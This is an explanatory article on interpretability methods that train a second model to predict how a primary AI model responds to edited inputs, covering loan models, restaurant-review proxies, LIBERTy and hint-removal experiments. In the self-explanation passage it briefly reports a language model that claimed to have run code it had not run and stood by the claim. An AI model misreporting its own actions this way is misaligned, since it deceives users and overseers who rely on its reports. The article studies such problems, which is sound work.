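# Training a Second AI Model to Predict How a Primary Model Would Respond to Hypothetical Inputs

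## The two models and the question put to the second

One way to explain an AI system's behaviour is to train a second AI model to predict it. The system being explained is called the primary model. It might be a program that grants or refuses loans, a classifier that scores restaurant reviews, or a language model such as one behind a chatbot. The second model, called the interpreter, receives an input that the primary model has already handled and a change to that input, then predicts what the primary model would do with the changed version. Researchers call the changed version a hypothetical or counterfactual input, and the primary model's output on it the counterfactual response.

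People turn to such methods because they cannot tell from the system itself why it made a decision. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many numbers called weights. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs on a large set of examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, observe that engineers specify how such a network learns but not what it learns. Even tiny networks are hard to follow. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, built one that predicts law students' grades from only three facts about each student, and it had 941 weights.

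Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, studied when American law demands explanations from human decision-makers. They listed three questions that a useful explanation might answer: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases were decided differently. An interpreter learns to answer the second question. Good answers to it also help with the other two, because one can change factors one at a time to see which matter, or alter one case step by step until it matches the other. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, ask this question in general form: what would the model do if input X became some relevant counterfactual version X′?

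### A refused loan

Wachter and colleagues give the example of a loan model that rejects an applicant with an income of £30,000, with the explanation that an income of £45,000 would have brought an offer. Suppose this model takes as inputs income, existing debt, years in the current job and missed payments. An interpreter for it would receive the original application and an instruction to change only the income, to £45,000. It predicts an offer without being given the loan model's output for the altered application. Someone then runs the loan model on the altered application to check the prediction.

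One correct prediction proves little, because an interpreter that predicted an offer for everyone whose income went up would have passed the same test. That interpreter would fail on another applicant, also on £30,000, who has missed three payments, if the loan model still refused this person at £45,000. A fair test therefore needs many applications, including some where the change makes no difference to the decision.

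Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed much the same check for regulators. They treat the explanation system as separate from the AI system, give both the same inputs and small variations on them, and compare the outputs. The comparison shows how often the two systems agree and in which cases the explanation fails. Agreement is one measure of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what drives the primary model. They ask for agreement only across related cases. An explanation about an elderly, frail patient should hold for a similar patient who is a little less frail, but it need not hold for a young cancer patient.

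The prediction is about the loan model, not the applicant's life. A real pay rise might come with a new job, and the loan model might then refuse the loan because the applicant has only just started. The interpreter should not account for this unless the hypothetical form includes the new job. Wachter and colleagues point out that one can describe how a decision depends on its inputs without knowing what causes what in the world, though one can change income and career together to make the case more realistic.

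Changing only one thing about a photograph or a piece of writing is often harder than changing one box on a form. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a security system that reads faces. Testing whether it discriminates by gender would require another face that is similar in every way except gender. Texts raise the same difficulty, so researchers use approximate counterfactuals, which are real texts that stand in for the ideal edit.

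### Training and testing an interpreter

The work starts with a collection of ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues used restaurant reviews. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice exam questions with an added hint such as "Hint: B". *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) drew mainly on real conversations between people and chatbots.

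The researchers next create hypothetical versions of the inputs. People can rewrite the reviews, a script can delete the hint, or an AI agent can propose edits that look likely to matter. The researchers then run the primary model on the original and edited inputs and record what it does. One run is enough for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a single reply may not be typical. For their evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 replies to each prompt and measured how often the behaviour in question appeared before and after the edit.

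These records become lessons for the interpreter, usually by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes a network that has already learned from a large body of general material and continues its training on a smaller set of examples chosen for one job. Each example here contains the original input, a description of the change, and the response that the primary model really gave. The training procedure compares the interpreter's answer with the recorded one and shifts the interpreter's weights slightly, so that the recorded answer becomes more likely next time. Written out, the quantity to minimise for each example is

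loss = −log p(r | x, e)

where x is the original input, e the edit, r the recorded response, and p the probability that the interpreter gives to r. If the interpreter gave the true response a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gave it 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, so confident mistakes cost the most. Li and colleagues train with a loss of this form.

When the record is a rate rather than a single answer, the interpreter can predict a probability and receive a penalty equal to the squared difference between its prediction and the true rate. This rule is known as the Brier score. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an interpreter trained partly in this way. If the primary model shows a behaviour in 24 of 30 replies to the edited input, the true rate is 0.8. The penalty is then 0 for a prediction of 0.8, 0.09 for a prediction of 0.5, and 0.64 for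 a prediction of 0.

The primary model's weights normally stay frozen while the interpreter is trained, because if training changed the primary model, the interpreter would be describing a model that no longer exists. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, however, the interpreter shares its weights with the primary model and answers in a separate role, so training one also changes the other. The researchers therefore alternated the interpreter's training with steps that pulled the primary model's replies back towards its original behaviour.

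Testing uses cases the interpreter has not seen, because a network can memorise its training examples. If most edits leave the primary model's answer unchanged, an interpreter that always predicts "no change" will look accurate, which is why Li and colleagues built their data so that the hint altered the answer in roughly half the cases. Inputs from a new source make a harder test. Karvonen and colleagues trained on edits to one collection of conversations and tested on edits to transcripts produced by an automated testing tool.

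### What an interpreter can return

The most direct answer the second model can give is a prediction of the primary model's output. In the loan example, this is "offer" or "refuse". Wu and colleagues trained interpreters that predict the sentiment rating of a review after one aspect of it has changed, such as its verdict on the food. The difference between the predicted rating and the original gives an estimate of the concept effect, which here is the influence of the food on the score.

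A yes-or-no answer about whether an edit matters is less informative but easier to collect and score. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, the language model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, stating the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers. When the function's two parameters were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", the error appeared in 1 reply of 30. The interpreter has to say whether that renaming would change the description, and the right answer is yes. The researchers counted a claim that an edit would change the behaviour as true if the edit moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved it by at most 15, and they left out cases in between. If a loan model has only two outputs, knowing that its decision would change is enough to know the new decision. A language model has many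 possible answers, so Li and colleagues had their interpreters state both whether the answer would change and what it would become.

Interpreters can also answer in free text. For the code error, the answer might be roughly that the model relied on the parameter names and did not follow the arithmetic. This kind of answer is the most useful to a person, because it can name a cause that nobody had thought to ask about, but it is also the hardest to check. No single run of the primary model can show whether the description is true, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the written explanations in their own data are probably partly wrong or miss something important. They base every test label on the measured effect of an edit instead. One indirect check is simulatability, which is whether the description helps a reader predict what the primary model does on other inputs.

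### Four other ways to ask why

Several better-known methods resemble this one, and papers often discuss them together. The table applies each to the refused loan, with invented answers.

| Method | What one supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | The application and a change: income of £45,000 | A prediction: offer |
| Smallest-change search | The application and the desired result: an offer | An altered application: income of £45,000 |
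| Simple local model (LIME) | The application | A short list of weights: low income counts strongly against, a clean payment record counts slightly in favour |
| Probe | The loan model's internal numbers and a property to look for | An estimate of that property: the applicant is probably under 30 |
| Self-explanation | A question in words, if the primary model can converse | A sentence: "I refused because the income was too low" |

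A smallest-change search fixes the output and looks for an input, which is the reverse of what an interpreter does. In the version by Wachter and colleagues, a computer adjusts the input x′ to make two quantities small: the gap between the model's output f(x′) and the desired output y′, and the distance d(x, x′) from the original case. The search runs the primary model itself, so nobody has to train a second model or check separately that the output really changes. However, the nearest input may make no sense. In the law-school example, where race was coded as 0 or 1, the first searches returned students with a race of 0.3 or −0.4, and the researchers had to force the variable back to permitted values. Each result also shows only one way to get a different outcome, so a result that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part. An interpreter can answer a question about race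 directly, but its answer may be false.

LIME is the most closely related method. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) start with one case, such as a message that a classifier has labelled as about atheism. They delete words at random to make many variants, run the classifier on each, and give more weight to the variants that most resemble the original. Then they fit a simple formula to the results, with a limit on how many words it may use, and this formula is the explanation. LIME showed that a classifier that had scored 94% on unseen messages was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion.

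LIME also trains a model on a primary model's responses to altered inputs. But people read LIME's model itself, so it has to be small. It is also accurate only near one case, so each new case needs a new model. Wachter and colleagues add that such local models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there is only one variable. An interpreter serves many cases. It can be as large as the primary model because people read its answers rather than its workings, which may be as opaque as the primary model's.

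A probe reads the primary model's activations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next as the model processes an input. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a probe as a classifier that predicts some property from these activations. For example, one could train a probe to identify nouns from the activations of a model that judges whether a text is favourable. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, but the model may not use it. Belinkov counts this as a main limitation of the method, and cites an experiment in which a probe could learn to detect a property that was of no use for the model's own task. Barez and colleagues likewise say that research from 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain, and urge care in drawing conclusions from it.

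The two approaches can overlap. Li and colleagues also trained interpreters that receive activations and predict how the primary model's answer changes when a researcher overwrites some of the model's internal numbers. Such an interpreter still learns from the primary model's response to a change, whereas an ordinary probe learns from labels for the property.

One can ask a language model directly how it would respond to a hypothetical input, but ordinary training gives little reason to expect a true answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* suggests that such training rewards accurate statements about the outside world but not about the model itself. In one case it describes, a language model claimed to have run some code when it had not, and stood by the claim when the user asked about it. Li and colleagues put the hint question to Qwen3-8B, a small language model,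 without giving it any special training. It predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, when the answer actually changed in about half.

The same model can still be the starting point for an interpreter. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on records of what the original did with and without the hint, and the copy then gave the fully correct answer, including the new choice, in 83.4% of cases. Researchers often call this self-explanation too, but the copy is strictly a second model, because its weights have changed and it describes the model from before the training.

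## Proxy models trained on original and edited texts

The simplest way to change an input is to hide part of it, and early interpreter models learned to predict the effect of doing so. In *CXPlain*, Schwab and Karlen (2019) run a primary model on inputs whose correct answers are known. They run it once on each full input, then once more for each feature with that feature masked, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value in the data. If masking a feature raises the primary model's error, the feature was helping.

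Suppose the loan model's error on one application is 0.2 when it receives all four facts about the applicant. The error is 0.8 without the income, 0.4 without the existing debt, 0.2 without the years in the job and 0.4 without the missed payments. The increases are therefore 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0.2. Schwab and Karlen divide each increase by their total, here 1, so income gets 60% of the importance. A second network then learns to predict these shares from the application alone. Creating its training data takes N(p + 1) runs of the primary model for N inputs with p features, or 5,000 runs for 1,000 loan applications. After training, the second network can explain a new application without the correct answer or any further runs of the primary model.

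Schwab and Karlen also trained groups of interpreters on random resamples of the same data and used the spread of their answers to measure uncertainty. This measure correlated strongly with the answers' accuracy on new data, so a wide spread suggests the answers may be less accurate. Later work on images also used masking, but trained the interpreter to produce a map of the important regions by comparing the primary model's output on the masked image with its output on the whole image.

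Masking shows how much a model relies on a feature, but most questions about hypothetical inputs involve changing a feature's value rather than removing it. The loan model's reaction to a blank income field is little help in predicting its reaction to £45,000. Removing and changing differ even more with text, because deleting the word "lobster" from a restaurant review does not produce a review by someone who disliked the lobster. Wu and colleagues' Causal Proxy Models (preprint 2022, International Conference on Machine Learning 2023) explain how a model responds to such changes. Each proxy learns to imitate one primary model, both on real texts and on versions in which one aspect has changed.

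### The text that nobody wrote

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a toy review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Suppose a classifier gives it four stars out of five, and we want to know how much of that rating is due to the food. The right comparison is with the classifier's rating of the review the same person would have written if the lobster had been bad and the rest of the evening the same, but no such review exists.

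Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A doctor can observe a patient with a drug or without it, but never both at once. Wu and colleagues point out that the problem remains even though a neural network is deterministic and every step can be inspected, because the input needed for the comparison is missing.

Wu and colleagues describe the ideal text with a small causal model. A diner's experience determines four concepts: food quality, service, ambiance and noise level. These concepts and the circumstances in which the diner writes determine the review. The ideal counterfactual is the review the diner would have written if one concept had been different and everything else, including the diner's mood and habits, had stayed the same. Since nobody can repeat the meal with only one concept changed, researchers use approximate counterfactuals, and Wu and colleagues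 compare two kinds.

One is a human edit, as in the CEBaB benchmark (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark). Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 real reviews from the booking website OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them in specific ways, such as making the food negative or removing any mention of the service. This brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five other crowdworkers checked each edit, and five rated each full text from one to five stars. In the paper's toy example, "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter" gets two stars, and the version that doesn't mention the food gets three.

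The other kind is a sampled match, a different real review with the right combination of labels. The toy review is positive about food and ambiance and negative about service, and it doesn't mention noise. To change the food, one looks for a review that is negative about food but has the same other three labels. That review may describe cold soup in another city, and its writer may be harsher, so any difference in the classifier's output reflects more than the food. But matches take almost no work to find where the labels already exist, and they are plentiful. Wu and colleagues obtained 74,574 sampled pairs and 19,684 human-edited pairs from CEBaB's training portion.

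### Measuring a concept effect and the error in predicting it

Let f be the primary model, x the original text and x′ its edited version. The output f(x) is a list of five probabilities, one for each star rating. The concept effect for this pair is

effect = f(x′) − f(x)

which is also a list of five numbers. Averaged over many reviews, it gives the general influence of a concept on the classifier. Abraham and colleagues concentrate on individual effects, because they want to know what produced the output on an actual input. An explanation method receives x and a description of the change, but not x′, and returns its own estimate of the effect. The method's error is the distance between the two lists, averaged over all test pairs.

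Three distances serve this purpose. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squared differences. It reflects mistakes in both the direction and the size of the effect. The cosine distance depends only on direction, meaning which ratings gain probability and which lose it, and in what proportions. The norm difference compares only overall size.

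Suppose a classifier gives a mixed review the probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) for one to five stars, an average of 3.0 stars. After a crowdworker edits the review to say the food was terrible, the classifier outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0), an average of 1.8. The interpreter, which has not seen the edited review, predicts (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0), an average of 2.0.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
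|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Predicted effect | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The L2 error is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. The cosine distance is only about 0.01, so the interpreter predicts the direction of bad food's effect on this classifier's rating almost exactly. It underestimates the size of the effect, predicting a length of 0.40 when the true length is 0.53, so the norm difference is about 0.13. An interpreter that predicted no change would have an L2 error of 0.53 here.

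With these measures, Abraham and colleagues tested several established explanation methods that estimate the influence of concepts. Most did no better than a simple baseline that trained no interpreter. The baseline found a review with the desired labels, ran the classifier on it and subtracted the output for the original review.

### How a proxy learns

A proxy g has two jobs, each with its own loss. On unedited reviews it should give the same output as the primary model:

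mimic loss = CE(f(x), g(x))

CE stands for cross-entropy, which extends the loss in the previous section from a single recorded answer to a list of probabilities. It multiplies each probability from the primary model by the logarithm of the proxy's probability for the same rating, adds up the results and reverses the sign. The loss is lowest when the proxy's probabilities match the primary model's. Wu and colleagues use a smoothed version, a standard choice when one network learns to imitate another.

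The proxy's other job is to predict the output on the edited text without seeing that text. In the simpler version, the researchers attach a new token to the original review. A token is a unit of text that the network handles as one item, usually a word or part of a word, but this one is an artificial symbol that stands for an instruction such as "food becomes negative". Four concepts with three possible values require at most twelve such symbols. Each begins as a list of random numbers and acquires its meaning during training, through the loss

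token loss = CE(f(x′), g(x; t))

where t is the added token. In the worked case, f(x′) is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0). Without smoothing, the loss would be about 1.89 if the proxy ignored the token and repeated the output for the original review. It would be 1.21 for the interpreter's prediction and 1.17 for a perfect one. Training minimises a weighted sum of the mimic loss and the token loss over all pairs, while the primary model stays frozen.

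The more elaborate version gives the proxy no written instruction. The researchers reserve a block of the proxy's activations for each concept and carry out the change by swapping the contents of a block. For BERT, a text classifier with 12 layers, each block consists of 192 numbers in the tenth layer. A change of the food to negative then works as follows:

1. The researchers pick any other review that is negative about the food, such as the complaint about cold soup, run the proxy on it and save the contents of the food block.
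2. They run the proxy on the lobster review and, when the computation reaches the tenth layer, overwrite its food block with the saved numbers.
3. The proxy completes the computation from there and outputs five probabilities.
4. The loss compares these with the primary model's output on the edited lobster review.

swap loss = CE(f(x′), g(x with the food block of s))

In this example, s is the review about the soup. It needs to share only the lobster review's low opinion of the food. The proxy's only information about the change in food comes from the swapped block, so the loss can fall only if training puts the information about food into that block. Another loss trains a small classifier to predict the concept's label from the block, which also helps concentrate the information there. By removing parts of the method, Wu and colleagues found that the swapping was the main source of this version's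 accuracy.

Once trained, neither version needs an edited text. A user supplies a new review and either a token or a donor review from the training set. The estimated effect is the proxy's prediction minus f(x), the primary model's real output on the new review.

Each proxy starts as a copy of the primary model, with the same architecture and weights. It therefore gives the same outputs as the primary model on unedited reviews before training begins, and has to learn only how to respond to the token or the swap. This is a considerable advantage, and it limits what the results can show. Although Wu and colleagues call the primary model a black box, their procedure requires a copy of its weights, which an outside auditor of a commercial system would often not have. The main results also do not show how well an unrelated network would do as the proxy.

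Users can also ask only about the concepts covered in the proxy's training, which for restaurant reviews were food, service, ambiance and noise. If the classifier gives lower ratings to reviews with spelling mistakes, users can't ask about that effect because the proxy has no token for it.

### Results on restaurant reviews

Wu and colleagues built proxies for four classifiers that predict star ratings. Three of the classifiers were Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and the fourth was an LSTM, an older type of network. The table gives the L2 errors in the preprint (lower is better), averaged over three training runs.

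| Primary model | Best earlier method | GPT-3 edits, sampled pairs | Token proxy, sampled pairs | Swap proxy, sampled pairs | GPT-3 edits, human pairs | Token proxy, human pairs | Swap proxy, human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
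| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The column for the best earlier method is a demanding standard because it lists the lowest error that any previously tested method reached for each classifier and each distance. Both proxies have lower L2 error than this for every classifier. For BERT, the token version cuts the error by about 15% with sampled pairs and by about 40% with human edits. The paper slightly overstates the results when it says that the proxies win by a large margin in every setting, since the swap version trained on sampled pairs only ties with the best earlier method on the norm difference for RoBERTa, at 0.45.

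Using human edits helped far more than changing the architecture. Training on human edits instead of sampled pairs lowered the error of both proxies on all four classifiers, even though there were nearly four times as many sampled pairs. With human edits, the token and swap versions differ little, and mostly by no more than the variation between training runs. Even so, an error of 0.45 is about three times the error in the worked case.

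The earlier methods had no edited texts to learn from, so the proxies might have done better only because they had more data. To test this, Wu and colleagues gave the same pairs to S-Learner, one of the strongest individual methods in the original CEBaB tests. S-Learner predicts the four concept labels of a review, then uses a simple formula to turn them into a rating. To predict the effect of a change, it alters one label and applies the formula again. With human edits, its error for BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. Wu and colleagues conclude that the proxies did better because they were trained directly on the primary model's responses to changes. The comparison only partly supports this, because S-Learner reduces each review to four labels and so has little room to benefit from additional texts of any kind.

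The comparison with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, is closer. GPT-3 received a few example pairs and wrote an edited version of the review, and the researchers then ran the classifier on the result instead of having GPT-3 predict its output. With human edits as examples, this method matched the proxies on L2 error for BERT and beat them on all three distances for the LSTM. With sampled pairs as examples, its L2 errors were clearly worse than the proxies', probably because each pair contains two unrelated reviews and so doesn't show GPT-3 what a careful edit looks like. Even then, it estimated the overall size of effects better than either proxy for BERT and RoBERTa. Wu and colleagues prefer a proxy partly for its lower cost and delay, since each GPT-3 explanation required a call to a large commercial model. The strength of that argument depends on prices and on how often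 the same question comes up, which a later section discusses.

The test favours proxies trained on human edits because the test pairs come from the same pool of crowdworkers, who followed the same instructions. A proxy could lower its error by learning how the classifier responds to bad food, but also by learning how these crowdworkers tend to rewrite a review when told to make the food negative. Some of the improvement from 0.63 to 0.45 for BERT may come from the latter. The proxy's predictions would still be accurate for edits in the crowdworkers' style, but possibly less so for reviews by diners who really had a bad meal.

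### Putting the proxy in the original's place

A proxy also imitates the primary model on ordinary reviews, so it can replace it. Wu and colleagues measured performance with the macro-F1 score, which is the average, across the five ratings, of a measure that penalises both missed and false classifications. A perfect score is 1. The swap proxies trained on human edits scored 0.69 for BERT, 0.71 for RoBERTa, 0.68 for GPT-2 and 0.59 for the LSTM, compared with 0.70, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 for the original models. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that an organisation could discard the original classifier and use the proxy both to rate reviews and to explain the ratings.

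They then tested how well each proxy predicts its own behaviour, using the same calculation as before but with the proxy in place of the primary model. The true effect is now the change in the proxy's output when it reads the edited review, and the predicted effect is the change when it reads the original review with a token or a swapped block. For GPT-2, the L2 error of the swap version trained on sampled pairs fell from 0.51 when explaining the primary model to 0.41 when explaining itself, and for the LSTM it fell from 0.64 to 0.41. With human edits, the swap version's error also fell for all four classifiers, for example from 0.47 to 0.37 for RoBERTa.

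The paper reports better self-explanation for both versions, but in its results the token version trained on sampled pairs had the same error in both roles, to two decimal places, for RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the LSTM. A new token evidently links the prediction to the rest of the network less closely than a swap does. In the swap version, the prediction about bad food passes through the same block that the proxy uses to read a real complaint about food, so an error in one is likely to come with an error in the other.

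Replacing the original model with the proxy would remove one source of error, the differences between the two models, but it would not help people the original had already judged. If a bank replaced its loan model this way, the proxy's explanations of its own decisions might not apply to an applicant the old model had refused last year. The bank would also have to test the proxy as a new system, because two models with the same overall score can disagree about individual cases.

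With the swap version, researchers can also trace which words affect the rating through a particular concept. Wu and colleagues adapted an existing method that credits each word with a share of the output, and counted only the influence that passes through one concept's block. Their single example is a review that complains of loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the waiters and the pasta. "Loud" was the strongest negative word for noise, and "friendly" and "waiter" stood out as positive for service. The method also credited "delicious" to service, which helped to reveal a mistake in the proxy. The original classifier showed no such pattern. A later section considers whether readable blocks of this kind make an interpreter less opaque.

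### Concept effects in larger language models

All four classifiers were small by 2022 standards, and restaurant reviews are short and simple. Researchers have since measured concept effects in larger language models, but mostly to compare other kinds of explanation.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses them to check language models' explanations of their own answers. The method puts original and altered questions to a model, estimates from the answers how much each concept matters, and compares this with the influence that the model's explanations imply. The questions come from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and MedQA, which is drawn from medical exams. The MedQA alterations remove a concept, while some of the BBQ alterations replace one concept with another. The estimate comes from a statistical model that allows the effect of a concept, such as gender, to differ from question to question.

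In the sample of BBQ explanations that the researchers checked, the models usually cited people's behaviour and did not mention their identity, even when the question had been altered. This omission is misleading only if identity influenced the answer. To determine whether it did, the study measures the effects of identity by running the primary model on altered questions, without training an interpreter.

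In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of the missing text by controlling how every text is generated. They built three datasets: interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work, posts describing symptoms of a disease, and personal statements by job applicants. For the job applicants, a set of equations determines how characteristics such as gender influence education and work experience, and how these influence the applicant's quality. A program draws values from the equations, with some random noise, and GPT-4o turns them into a personal statement, using a persona with invented personal details and a template based on a real statement.

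To create the counterfactual, the researchers change one value, such as gender, and recompute everything that depends on it with the same noise. GPT-4o then writes a new statement from the same template and persona, with the randomness in its word choice switched off. This produces the text that CEBaB's editors could only approximate. But the change can be broader than in a CEBaB edit. If gender influences education in the equations, changing the gender can also change the degree on the CV, much as a pay rise in the loan example could come with a new job.

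The tests covered five primary models, from small classifiers to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One explanation method used a language model to write edited texts, as the earlier comparison did with GPT-3. Five others found a matching text among existing ones, and the rest erased a concept from the activations or assigned it a share of the output. Toker and colleagues combined the three CEBaB distances into one average error and added a score called order-faithfulness, the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes raises a given output more.

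The best method matched texts that a network trained on the same task represents similarly. Its average error was 0.34 and its order-faithfulness 0.74, compared with 0.55 and 0.49 for edits by a language model. An order-faithfulness of 0.49 is about what guessing would give. Earlier researchers had found the opposite on CEBaB, where edits by language models did better than matching.

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to CEBaB's use of human edits as reference texts. They argue that people and language models both tend to change a review as little as possible, so a method that edits like a person scores well on CEBaB whether or not it captures the real effect. The criticism also applies to proxies trained on CEBaB's edits, and it strengthens the doubt about how much of their improvement would carry over to other texts.

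However, the new benchmark has its own bias. Its matching methods select from texts produced by the same equations and language model as the reference texts, so the candidates resemble the references in style and content. Toker and colleagues say this is why matching does consistently well, and count it in favour of matching. One could equally say that each benchmark favours the substitute that most resembles its own reference. In response to worries about artificial data, Toker and colleagues argue that an explanation has to be faithful to the primary model, not to the world, and that the model's response to a synthetic text is as real as any other. This is right, but it doesn't establish whether the methods would rank the same on texts that people wrote.

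The best matching method also did much better on some primary models than on others. Its error was 0.16 for DeBERTa-v3, a small classifier trained on the benchmark's data, but 0.39 for the language model Qwen-2.5 and 0.48 for GPT-4o. The network that judges similarity is a small classifier trained for the same task, so it probably has much in common with DeBERTa-v3 and little with GPT-4o. Causal Proxy Models have a stronger form of this advantage because they begin as copies of the primary model. The main tests covered eight other methods, so they provide no direct counterpart to the Causal Proxy Models' results on restaurant reviews.

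The benchmark also shows how strongly the primary models react to each concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, which received no training on the data, respond less to race, gender and age than the three smaller models do, and they attribute this to the developers' efforts to reduce bias. In the job applications, for example, GPT-4o's sensitivity to gender was 0.21, against 0.43 for DeBERTa-v3. In the nurse interviews, however, GPT-4o reacted to race more than any of the other four models did, at 0.72. A simpler explanation for some of the difference is that the smaller models learned from data in which the equations made these characteristics matter, and GPT-4o did not.

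For someone checking a hiring system, the concept rankings are more worrying than the average errors. The three concepts with the largest real effect on GPT-4o's judgement of job applicants were work experience, education and race. The best matching method ranked education, work experience and age highest, while the method using a language model's edits ranked education, work experience and socioeconomic status highest. Both methods found the two influences an employer would expect but missed race.

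## Language models trained to say how another model's answer would change

The proxies for restaurant reviews could predict the effect of a change only if it involved one of four concepts fixed in advance. If the interpreter is a language model, a user can describe the change in an ordinary sentence and get a sentence back. Li and colleagues trained such interpreters and described them in a paper that appeared in November 2025, with a revised version in February 2026. They asked the interpreters three kinds of question, and compared those that began as copies of the primary model with those that began as other models to find out whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself.

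### One loss for three questions

All the questions follow the same recipe. The researchers choose a question q about the primary model M and obtain the answer T(M, q) with a procedure T that they already trust, such as an experiment on the model. The interpreter then learns to give this answer without the procedure:

loss = −average over q of log p(T(M, q) | q)

Here p is the probability the interpreter assigns to the procedure's answer. The loss for predicting a recorded response to an edited input is a special case in which q contains an input and an edit, and T means running the primary model on the edited input. Because the interpreter learns to reproduce the procedure's answers, it can also learn the procedure's mistakes.

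One question is what a feature inside the primary model represents. A feature is a pattern in the activations, and researchers interpret it by looking at the words on which it is strong. If these are "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a suitable description is "city names". The interpreter receives the feature's numbers where it would normally receive the numbers for a word. Li and colleagues took ready-made descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database in which language models had labelled features of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. These labels are often poor. The researchers examined 100 of the interpreter's descriptions that had scored zero, and attributed about 44 of the zeros to bad labels and only about 27 to plain errors by the interpreter.

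Another question is how the primary model's answer changes when researchers replace some of its activations. Suppose the model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers run it on "Rome is the capital of", save the activations at one position, and write them over the matching ones in the Paris run, much as in the swap proxies. The answer may stay the same or change to "Italy". The interpreter receives the Paris sentence, the saved activations and where they were inserted, and has to predict whether the answer changes and, if so, what it becomes.

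A fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right for Qwen3-8B in 64.0% of cases, and a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did so in 54.1%. With Llama as the primary model, its own fine-tuned copy scored 48.6% and the fine-tuned Qwen scored 41.7%. Without training, neither model exceeded about 5% on itself. Li and colleagues also trained a Qwen copy that did not receive the saved activations. It still scored 59.9%, so most of the Qwen copy's success came from the sentence and the place of the replacement. It also scored higher than the fine-tuned Llama that received the activations.

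### Removing a planted hint

The remaining question, about removing part of the input, comes closest to the loan example. It also avoids the difficulty with the lobster review, because deleting a line produces exactly the hypothetical input in question and nobody needs an approximate counterfactual. The procedure for Qwen3-8B runs as follows:

1. The researchers take an exam question with four options and add a line such as "Hint: The answer is B", choosing the letter at random.
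2. They run Qwen3-8B on the question with the hint and record its answer, say B.
3. They delete the hint, run the model again and record the new answer, say D.
4. They turn the two answers into a sentence stating that the most likely output would change to D. If the model had answered B both times, the sentence would state that the output would remain B.
5. They show the interpreter the question with the hint, ask how the answer would change if the hint were removed, and train it to produce the sentence from step 4.

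The interpreter has to predict which letter Qwen3-8B would choose without the hint and whether it follows the hint. If Qwen3-8B followed every hint, the interpreter would only need to predict its choice without the hint, because the answer would change exactly when that choice differed from the hinted letter.

Changed and unchanged answers are less evenly split in the paper's counts than in its text, which describes them as roughly equal in number. Removing the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer in 929 of 1,395 test cases, or two thirds. Llama's hint was presented only as the answer to a previous, unrelated question, and removing it changed 518 answers, or 37%. An interpreter that always predicted a change would be right in about two thirds of the Qwen cases, but it would score only about 40 out of 100 on macro-F1, which here averages over changed and unchanged cases.

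| Primary model | Interpreter | Fully correct (%) | Whether the answer changes (macro-F1) | Answer without the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copy of Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 71.3 | 67.8 |

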